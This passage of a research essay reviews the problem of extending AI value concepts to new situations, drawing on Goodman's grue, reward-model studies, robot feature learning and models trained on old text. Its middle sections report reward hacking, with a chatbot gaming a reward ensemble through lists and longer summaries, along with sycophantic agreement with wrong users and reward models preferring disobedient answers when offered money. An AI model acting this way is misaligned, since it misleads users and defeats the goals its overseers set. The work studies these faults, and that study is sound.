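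Learners also commonly extend values by ignoring features that never varied in the training data, which is how a learner comes to count a cheerful robot as a happy person. Ignoring such a feature might be a terrible mistake here, but it is right for most features.

### Values that flip at the next block

On AXRP, Daniel Filan gives the example of a bank customer whose values might reverse once the Bitcoin blockchain gets longer. Everyone should ignore the blockchain's length, even though everything the customer has done so far fits a reversal at the next block and no reversal equally well.

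Filan noted that a new feature can be irrelevant, like the length of the chain, or extremely important, as when somebody turns off everyone's consciousness. He wondered whether this makes a general method for extending values impossible. Armstrong answered that people can clearly tell the two cases apart. That is true, but an AI needs the same judgment or a substitute for it.

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about ordinary predictions. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue. The evidence fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, but nobody takes the second one seriously.

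Armstrong compared sudden reversals of value to grue. The natural justification for ignoring them is that values without a reversal are simpler. Goodman's reply to such arguments was that simplicity depends on the language. If "bleen" is the opposite of grue, a person who grew up with both words would define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it, and would find "green" more complicated. Piantadosi and colleagues face a small version of this problem. They admit that their model's predictions would change substantially if restarting the count were one of its basic operations. They leave it out because they see no independent reason to think that young children can do it easily.

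So simplicity can select the right hypothesis only if the AI starts with suitable basic concepts. In practice, this requirement may not be hard to meet. An AI that uses "grue" for emeralds would make bad predictions and do badly at almost everything, so its training will tend to remove such concepts. But a reversal in values doesn't cause bad predictions in the same way, because an AI could have an excellent model of the world and still pursue the wrong goal.

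Armstrong made an exception for reversals that show in behaviour, for instance when a person talks about cashing out or says that money is evil. This test is stronger than it looks because people, unlike emeralds, plan ahead. When someone pays into a pension for 30 years, that is evidence against many reversals during that time. But such evidence covers only changes the person can foresee, not how they would value something they have never thought about, such as a computer copy of themselves.

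His appeal to people's preferences about their own preferences adds information that a record of bank balances doesn't contain. But Goodman's problem still applies, because one can reinterpret a wish for stable values as a wish for stable values until the next block. The appeal also relies on knowing what counts as a good reason for a change, since people don't want their values to stay fixed whatever happens. Many are glad to have changed their minds about who should vote, for example.

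A more promising reply was that the AI should find out what the person wants the money for. If they want it to buy food, and a longer blockchain makes food no less nourishing, the AI has a reason to disregard the blockchain's length. With a good model of cause and effect, the AI can dismiss a huge number of features this way. It can also identify some important ones, such as consciousness, because turning that off would affect nearly everything people care about. The AI still needs to know what people want for its own sake, but that list is much shorter than a list of everything they want.

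Finally, Armstrong suggested that strange extensions might cancel out. This works for some of them. If one hypothesis adds a small bonus for a long blockchain and another subtracts the same amount, their average is the original value. But Filan pointed out that the average of a value and its reverse is indifference. If $U$ is the original value and $p$ is the probability that it doesn't flip, the average is

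$$pU + (1-p)(-U) = (2p-1)U$$

At $p = 0.5$ nothing is left of the original value. At $p = 0.99$, 98% of its strength remains.

With many possible reversals, equal treatment is even worse. Suppose an AI plans for the next 100 blocks, which take about 17 hours. It gives the same probability to "never flips" and to a single flip at each of the 100 blocks, so each of these 101 hypotheses gets $1/101$. After $n$ blocks, the average value is

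$$\left(1 - \frac{2n}{101}\right)U$$

This becomes negative at the 51st block. By the 100th it is about $-0.98U$, so the AI would try to empty the account. If the AI instead gave the reversals a combined probability of 1%, the average would never fall below $0.98U$. The two cases differ only in how the candidates are ranked.

Armstrong compared the rapid growth in the number of possible extensions to adding atoms to a room. Each new atom multiplies the possible arrangements, but physicists can still use statistics because nearly all arrangements of a gas give almost the same pressure. Possible extensions of a value don't give such similar results. If an AI includes every extension and its reverse and gives them all equal weight, they will cancel out and the AI will care about nothing.

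### What remains of the objection

None of this shows that extending a concept differs in kind from selecting a hypothesis. Reflective equilibrium is not an exception, even though people who use it can give up some of their original judgments. Ord distinguishes a strict version of his problem, where the answer must pass through every data point, from a flexible one, where it may miss some of them in return for a better overall form. Giving up a judgment corresponds to missing a data point in the flexible version. Diverse-hypothesis methods use something close to the strict version, though their designers could relax it.

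One can still doubt whether a given method can form the right candidate, and whether anything would make it prefer that candidate to the others. Ord divides a similar puzzle about evolution into the same two parts. Mutations can in theory produce any genome, which explains how evolution could come up with an eye or a wing when nothing like it existed. Survival and reproduction then determine which new forms spread. There can be just as many candidates for a value concept, but the world doesn't automatically remove the bad ones, since an AI that fills the universe with smiling robots might survive very well.

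These doubts apply differently to the cases that critics usually group together. With the cheerful robot, DivDis has trouble forming the candidate because its images show only humans. More varied images or a better network might solve this. With Armstrong's engineered slaves, candidates such as "give them what they want" and "give them what they would enjoy" are easy to form but hard to rank, and producing more of them wouldn't make ranking easier.

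A computer copy of a human mind could raise two different problems. A system without a suitable feature can't form the right candidate, but an engineer can fix this by improving what the system can represent. People who understand the technology perfectly may still disagree about whether the copy is a person, and resolving that requires somebody to decide what matters. The phrase "merely selecting among existing features" doesn't distinguish between these problems.

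## Whether large models already hold the needed features or can learn them

A model trained on much of what people have written may seldom lack a suitable feature. Its training text covers robots, brain death, uploaded minds and willing slaves, so it may already represent whatever a new case depends on. If it does, choosing among its features may be enough. Critics can reply that a model may hold a feature without using it, or that the next important feature may be one nobody has written about.

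### The tank detector

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the old fable about the network that was supposed to detect tanks. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days. They then used these pictures to fine-tune a CLIP model, which OpenAI had already trained to match images from the web with their captions.

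The fine-tuned classifier separated the labelled pictures perfectly. Leask and his co-authors then gave it unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. They ranked a random 30 of these by how strongly the classifier predicted a tank. Among the pictures ranked highest, more lacked a tank than had one.

Aligned AI's algorithm found a second classifier that fitted the same labels, and it sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly. A person only had to look at two pictures to see how the classifiers differed, one for each direction in which they disagreed most.

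It is hard to say how much of this the algorithm achieved. The web has many captioned pictures of tanks, so CLIP had very probably learned to represent tanks before Aligned AI showed it any. The algorithm may only have had to find an existing feature. The post gives no accuracy figures, and a reader who asked for technical details was told they would be in a forthcoming paper.

Running the same algorithm on a network without pretraining would have helped settle this. It might well have done badly, as DivDis did on Waterbirds without pretraining. Armstrong could reasonably welcome that result, because it would mean engineers can get a huge number of features from pretraining and use his methods to choose among them.

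### Having a feature without using it

Researchers often test what a network represents by comparing its internal geometry with human concepts, for example by checking whether "man" is to "king" as "woman" is to "queen". In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) point out that even a good match doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concept as people do, so one has to look at the judgments it makes.

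Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, did this with reward models built from LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. Each reward model read an instruction and two responses, and picked the response that followed the instruction better, so guessing would give 50%. Clymer and colleagues trained it on one kind of instruction and tested it on another, using 69 pairs of datasets. To estimate what the model was capable of, they also trained it on up to 650 examples of the second kind. They then calculated what they call elicitation:

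$$\text{El} = \frac{S}{T}$$

Here $S$ is the model's accuracy on the second kind of instruction after training on the first, and $T$ is its accuracy after training directly on the second. A low value means the model could make the right judgments but didn't.

In one of the stronger results, a model trained only on Python problems judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy, or 87% of the accuracy it was capable of. But Clymer and colleagues also designed tests to reveal whether the model had learned the wrong rule. After training on ordinary instructions, it favoured blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. In its training examples, following an instruction had always matched what a person on the internet might plausibly do.

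They combined 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark and tried seven training methods. The best method took the difference between the network's average internal activity on good and bad responses, and used that difference to judge new responses. It scored close to chance or worse on six of the pairs. It gained 12% over the model before fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning gained 4%, while a method that used everything the model was capable of would have gained 48%.

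Missing abilities don't explain most of these failures, because $T$ was close to 100% on most of the 69 pairs. The better explanation is that fine-tuning left old preferences in place. Before fine-tuning, the model preferred whichever response was more probable as text. After fine-tuning, it agreed with that preference on 70% of test examples and with the correct answer on only 66%. Larger models did better on pairs that were merely unusual, but on average no better on pairs designed to expose a wrong rule.

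These models are now very old, and 650 examples may have taught them something they didn't know, as Clymer and colleagues admit. The benchmark also doesn't test diverse-hypothesis methods, because its rules let a method see only one test example at a time and DivDis needs a whole collection of unlabelled examples. GENIES shows that a model can have an ability that ordinary training fails to bring out, which is the problem diverse-hypothesis methods are meant to solve.

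An ensemble might solve part of this problem if its members learned different rules. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the reward models in an ordinary ensemble differ in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random starting points and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the 25 were about equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they made different choices more than half the time.

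On a Reddit summarisation task, an ensemble of five models with different pretraining chose summaries that beat the baseline 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

Still, the members shared some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to score well with an ensemble, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%. In the human data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labels gave little reason to favour them. In another test, summaries doubled in length, and in a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries left out numbers. The ensemble didn't flag these problems because all its members gave the outputs high scores.

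Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the answers far from the human data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. This is worrying for value concepts, since unprecedented situations are also far from the data. The problem is probably worse for HyRe, whose 100 heads share one pretrained network. But nobody had trained these ensembles to disagree, and a diversity term might have produced a member that ignored lists. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later attempts to make reward ensembles more varied or reduce the computation they need, including several heads on one network and networks with specialised parts, which usually take more computation to run.

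### Steering which feature a model learns

If a model has the right feature but fine-tuning strengthens a different one, engineers can try to change which feature training strengthens. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents a simple way to do this. Suppose every answer in the fine-tuning data is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the engineers want the model to learn only the capitals. They put an instruction to speak Spanish in the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training has less effect on which language the model normally uses.

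The instruction works only if its meaning fits the unwanted trait. The paper suggests that it works by evoking associations from earlier training. If so, large models already hold at least some features that engineers can invoke by naming them. But someone has to know which feature to name, and the method has side effects. Inoculating against Spanish also changed how strongly the models learned to write in capitals, for reasons that remain unclear. Unwanted traits sometimes reappeared. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

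Engineers can use consistency training without naming a feature. They train a model to give consistent answers when they change the wording of a question, the answer format or the sampling method. One might hope this favours the intended rule over a superficial one. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models with deliberately induced faults.

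One of these faults came from ambiguous data. In the training examples, a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. These examples fit both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user". In the test, the user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. A model that had learned to agree with the user would confirm the wrong answer.

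| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading word in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 25% |

Consistency training usually made models agree more with users who were wrong. Africa and Mani think this is because agreeing is a stable habit that looks much the same however one asks, while exploiting a scoring flaw takes many forms. Another experiment suggests that choosing among a model's answers is part of the cause. When they fine-tuned models on one self-generated answer per question, without choosing among several, agreement with wrong users hardly changed.

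The restaurant reviews are the closest match to the smile and the printed word. In training, reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have scores of 3 or 4, and the test reversed this pattern. Consistency training reduced the models' reliance on the word about as often as it increased it. That makes sense, because a model can follow either rule with perfect consistency.

Africa and Mani induced all these faults artificially. The effect of consistency training also depends heavily on the starting model. It raised agreement with wrong users by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without instruction training, but made almost no difference in the instruction-tuned versions. Consistency training may be quite safe for a model that already follows the intended rule, but engineers can't use it to identify that rule.

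### Teaching a robot what it is missing

Sometimes none of a system's hypotheses uses the feature a person cares about. Robotics researchers have studied this with an arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. Suppose the robot's reward depends on the cup's tilt and height above the table. Someone pushes the arm away to protect a laptop from spills, but the robot has no feature for the distance to the laptop.

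The push also changes the height of the cup a little, so the robot may wrongly conclude that the person wants it higher. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) found that a robot that learns from every push picks up many unintended preferences in this way. It also found that the robot can measure how well its known features explain a push. Bobu and Tomlin (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, proposed that a robot with a poor explanation should ask for the missing feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give the full procedure:

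1. The person pushes the arm with an input $a_H$. The robot works out $a_H^*$, the most efficient push that would have changed its known features in the same way.
2. It calculates its confidence in those features:

$$\hat{\beta} \propto \frac{1}{\|a_H\|^2 - \|a_H^*\|^2}$$

3. If the person pushed much harder than the known features can explain, the confidence falls below a threshold and the robot asks for help.
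4. The person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strongest to one where it is weakest, for instance from directly above the laptop to a safe distance. This movement is called a feature trace.
5. A small neural network learns the feature from several traces. The robot adds it to its list and uses the original push to estimate how much it matters.

The network $\phi$ gives a number to each position $s$ of the arm. Training adjusts it so that earlier positions in a trace tend to get higher numbers than later ones, using the probability

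$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

that $s$ has more of the feature than $s'$. Every pair of positions in a trace provides a comparison, so a trace with 31 positions provides 465 and ten such traces provide 4,650. The person never has to put a number on anything.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method by withholding the distance to the laptop, the height above the table or the distance to a person, one feature at a time. The method recovered the true reward better than a standard one that learned a reward directly from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained about twice as many positions as the traces. For simple features, four traces were enough. In an online study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught features to a simulated arm. Their features were much closer to those taught by experts than to random ones.

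In all these tests, the person supplied the feature, and the robot only worked out that something was missing. The robot already received the positions of all the objects, so the new feature was a new way of using information it had. Without any information about the laptop's position, it could at best have learned to avoid one part of the table.

Recent work makes this kind of teaching easier. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people teach a feature by moving objects instead of the robot's arm. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that identifies which features its demonstrations left unclear, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that clarify them. Both methods still rely on a person who knows which features matter.

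Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, replaced this person's explanation with a proposal from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Their method, ALGAE, gives GPT-4o a description of the task, a human demonstration, and the path the robot would have chosen under its current reward. GPT-4o proposes one feature that would explain the difference between the demonstration and the robot's path, then writes code to calculate it. The robot learns new weights for its features and checks whether its path now resembles the demonstration. If it doesn't, GPT-4o proposes another feature.

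The scores below come from tests in which the relevant object had moved since the demonstration. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | GPT-4o chooses all features and weights at once | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding lava in a simple grid | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Distance to the laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
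| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Distance to the person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

ALGAE did best on features that are easy to guess. For the distance to the person, it did no better than asking GPT-4o for a complete reward. GPT-4o tended to include irrelevant features when it had to choose everything at once, and comparing two paths helped it leave those out.

Here GPT-4o supplied the feature, presumably from what people have written about coffee and laptops. The prompt helped considerably by giving the positions of the laptop and the person, describing the cup as fragile and likely to slip, and requesting a feature that could be calculated from positions. Peng and colleagues also used the true features to decide when the robot had learned enough. They acknowledge that the method works only where the language model's predictions match what the person wants.

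Current language models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so they could probably propose "is it human?" or "can it feel anything?" as features for the cheerful humanoid robot, which is an advantage over choosing among fixed hypotheses. But ALGAE detects a missing feature by comparing its plan with a person's demonstration, and there may be no demonstration for an unprecedented situation.

### Ideas that nobody had written down

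GPT-4o proposed only features that were already familiar to people. Some future cases may depend on an idea missing from a model's training data, so it would be useful to know whether models can form such ideas.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could independently arrive at something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, which he now expects within two to three years. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test that covers other known breakthroughs.

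The early cutoff is necessary because relativity appears many times in a modern model's training data. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try a cheaper approach, rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and asking models to reconstruct the solutions. This makes it harder to recite an answer, but the model may still recognise the idea.

Several groups have trained models on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model built by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (Willison, 2026). It learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a smaller model with an earlier cutoff. This model uses an average of 1.235 bits to encode each byte of text from before its cutoff and 1.604 for later text, about 30% more. One would expect this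 gap if the later text was new to the model, although changes in style and vocabulary could account for some of it.

The project closest to Hassabis's test is GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters. Its developer trained it with reinforcement learning to explain why 19th-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation for one version and recommends a later version as better.

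That score is hard to interpret. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training data for the standard GPT-1900 base model included some text written after 1900. Reinforcement learning could also give the model part of the answer, because whoever designs the rewards knows which explanations turned out to be right.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) used a much smaller model, with 110 million parameters, and an older scientific revolution. The model's training text placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. It occasionally produced statements close to the idea that the Earth moves, but it couldn't develop them into a coherent explanation. The paper suggests that the model may have had the right conceptual material but been too small to sustain an explanation over several sentences. Its failure is therefore weak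 evidence about large models.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues much more broadly that language models are structurally incapable of forming the premises of a theory like general relativity, though they could plausibly work out its consequences if given Einstein's assumptions. Einstein had too little experimental data to find those assumptions by generalising from it, and he couldn't deduce them because they were premises. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed a third ability, proposing a new explanation, which philosophers call abduction.

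Zahavy is probably right that data alone didn't lead Einstein to general relativity, but a language model might still be able to propose the theory's premises. It could combine old concepts into many candidates and work out what each one implies, much as the random search in the counting model found a rule that wasn't in any of its examples. We don't know whether this would ever produce general relativity, but one historical case can't show that it's impossible.

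Inventing physics and extending a value concept are different abilities. A new physical theory has to predict observations, so a machine can produce many theories and use experiments to eliminate the bad ones, but no experiment shows whether "person" should include a computer copy of a human mind. Extending a value concept often requires no new idea, so a model that failed Hassabis's test could still say sensible things about Armstrong's engineered slaves using the familiar concepts of wanting and enjoying. Passing the test would not prevent a model from deciding to maximise years of happy life by putting people on fast spaceships.

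An AI would need both abilities if a new kind of mind had some morally important property that no human word describes. The AI would first have to form a concept of that property, and then work out how much the property matters.

### Removing a feature on purpose

When a large model judges a strange case badly, it may lack the right feature, or have the feature but not use it. When it judges the case well, it may be repeating something in its training data, since philosophers and novelists have written at length about uploaded minds and happy servants. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by removing a feature from all of a model's training data and testing whether a value concept extends to that feature.

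The robot experiments by Bobu and colleagues were a small version of this. They took a feature off the robot's list, but they left the necessary information in its input and had a person teach the feature. A fuller version could use the drug that makes people smile but leaves them feeling nothing:

1. Filter a large collection of text so that smiles and happy feelings always go together. Actors, polite smiles and brave faces would all have to go. Train one language model on the filtered text and another of the same size on ordinary text, with any mention of such a drug removed from both.
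2. Check the filter by asking both models to tell sincere smiles from fake ones. If the filtered model does this easily, the feature has leaked in.
3. Fine-tune both models on the same labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, in which the smile and the feeling always agree.
4. Describe the drug to both models factually, without saying whether people who take it are happy, and ask them to judge.
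5. Ask about a second drug that turns people's skin blue and changes nothing else.

The second drug tests whether a model wrongly treats every new feature as important, as someone would if they thought a longer blockchain might reverse a person's values.

| Model trained on ordinary text | Model trained on filtered text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judges both drugs correctly | Fails | The judgment relied on a feature from pretraining |
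| Judges both drugs correctly | Judges both drugs correctly | A model can build the feature from a description |
| Fails | Fails | Holding the feature isn't enough |

The first result would support Armstrong on the many cases that human writing covers and the critics on the rest. The second would be the most encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to extend concepts by itself. After the third, researchers could test whether selection was the missing step by adding a diverse-hypothesis method during fine-tuning and seeing whether it helped the model trained on ordinary text.

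Nobody appears to have done this with a value concept and a large model. Filtering the training text would be the hardest part, because people have written about false smiles for as long as they have written about happiness. GPT-1900 shows how easily unwanted text gets in. Researchers could instead write artificial text about a simpler world, but "happy" might then mean much less to a model trained on it than it does to us.

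The models trained on old text offer an easier start. Researchers could tell a model with a 1913 cutoff that a patient's heart has been removed and replaced with another person's and that she is now sitting up and talking, then ask whether she is dead. Surgeons first transplanted a human heart decades after 1913, so the case would be absent from the training data. The relevant features would still be there, since people in 1913 knew that someone who talks is alive. The question would therefore test a new combination of existing features, not a missing feature.

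Both experiments need a verdict that people agree on beforehand. Most people would say that the drugged patients aren't happy and that the transplant patient is alive. People don't agree on a verdict about Armstrong's engineered slaves, so researchers would have to assess a model's reasoning about that case, as Kilov and colleagues did with everyday dilemmas.
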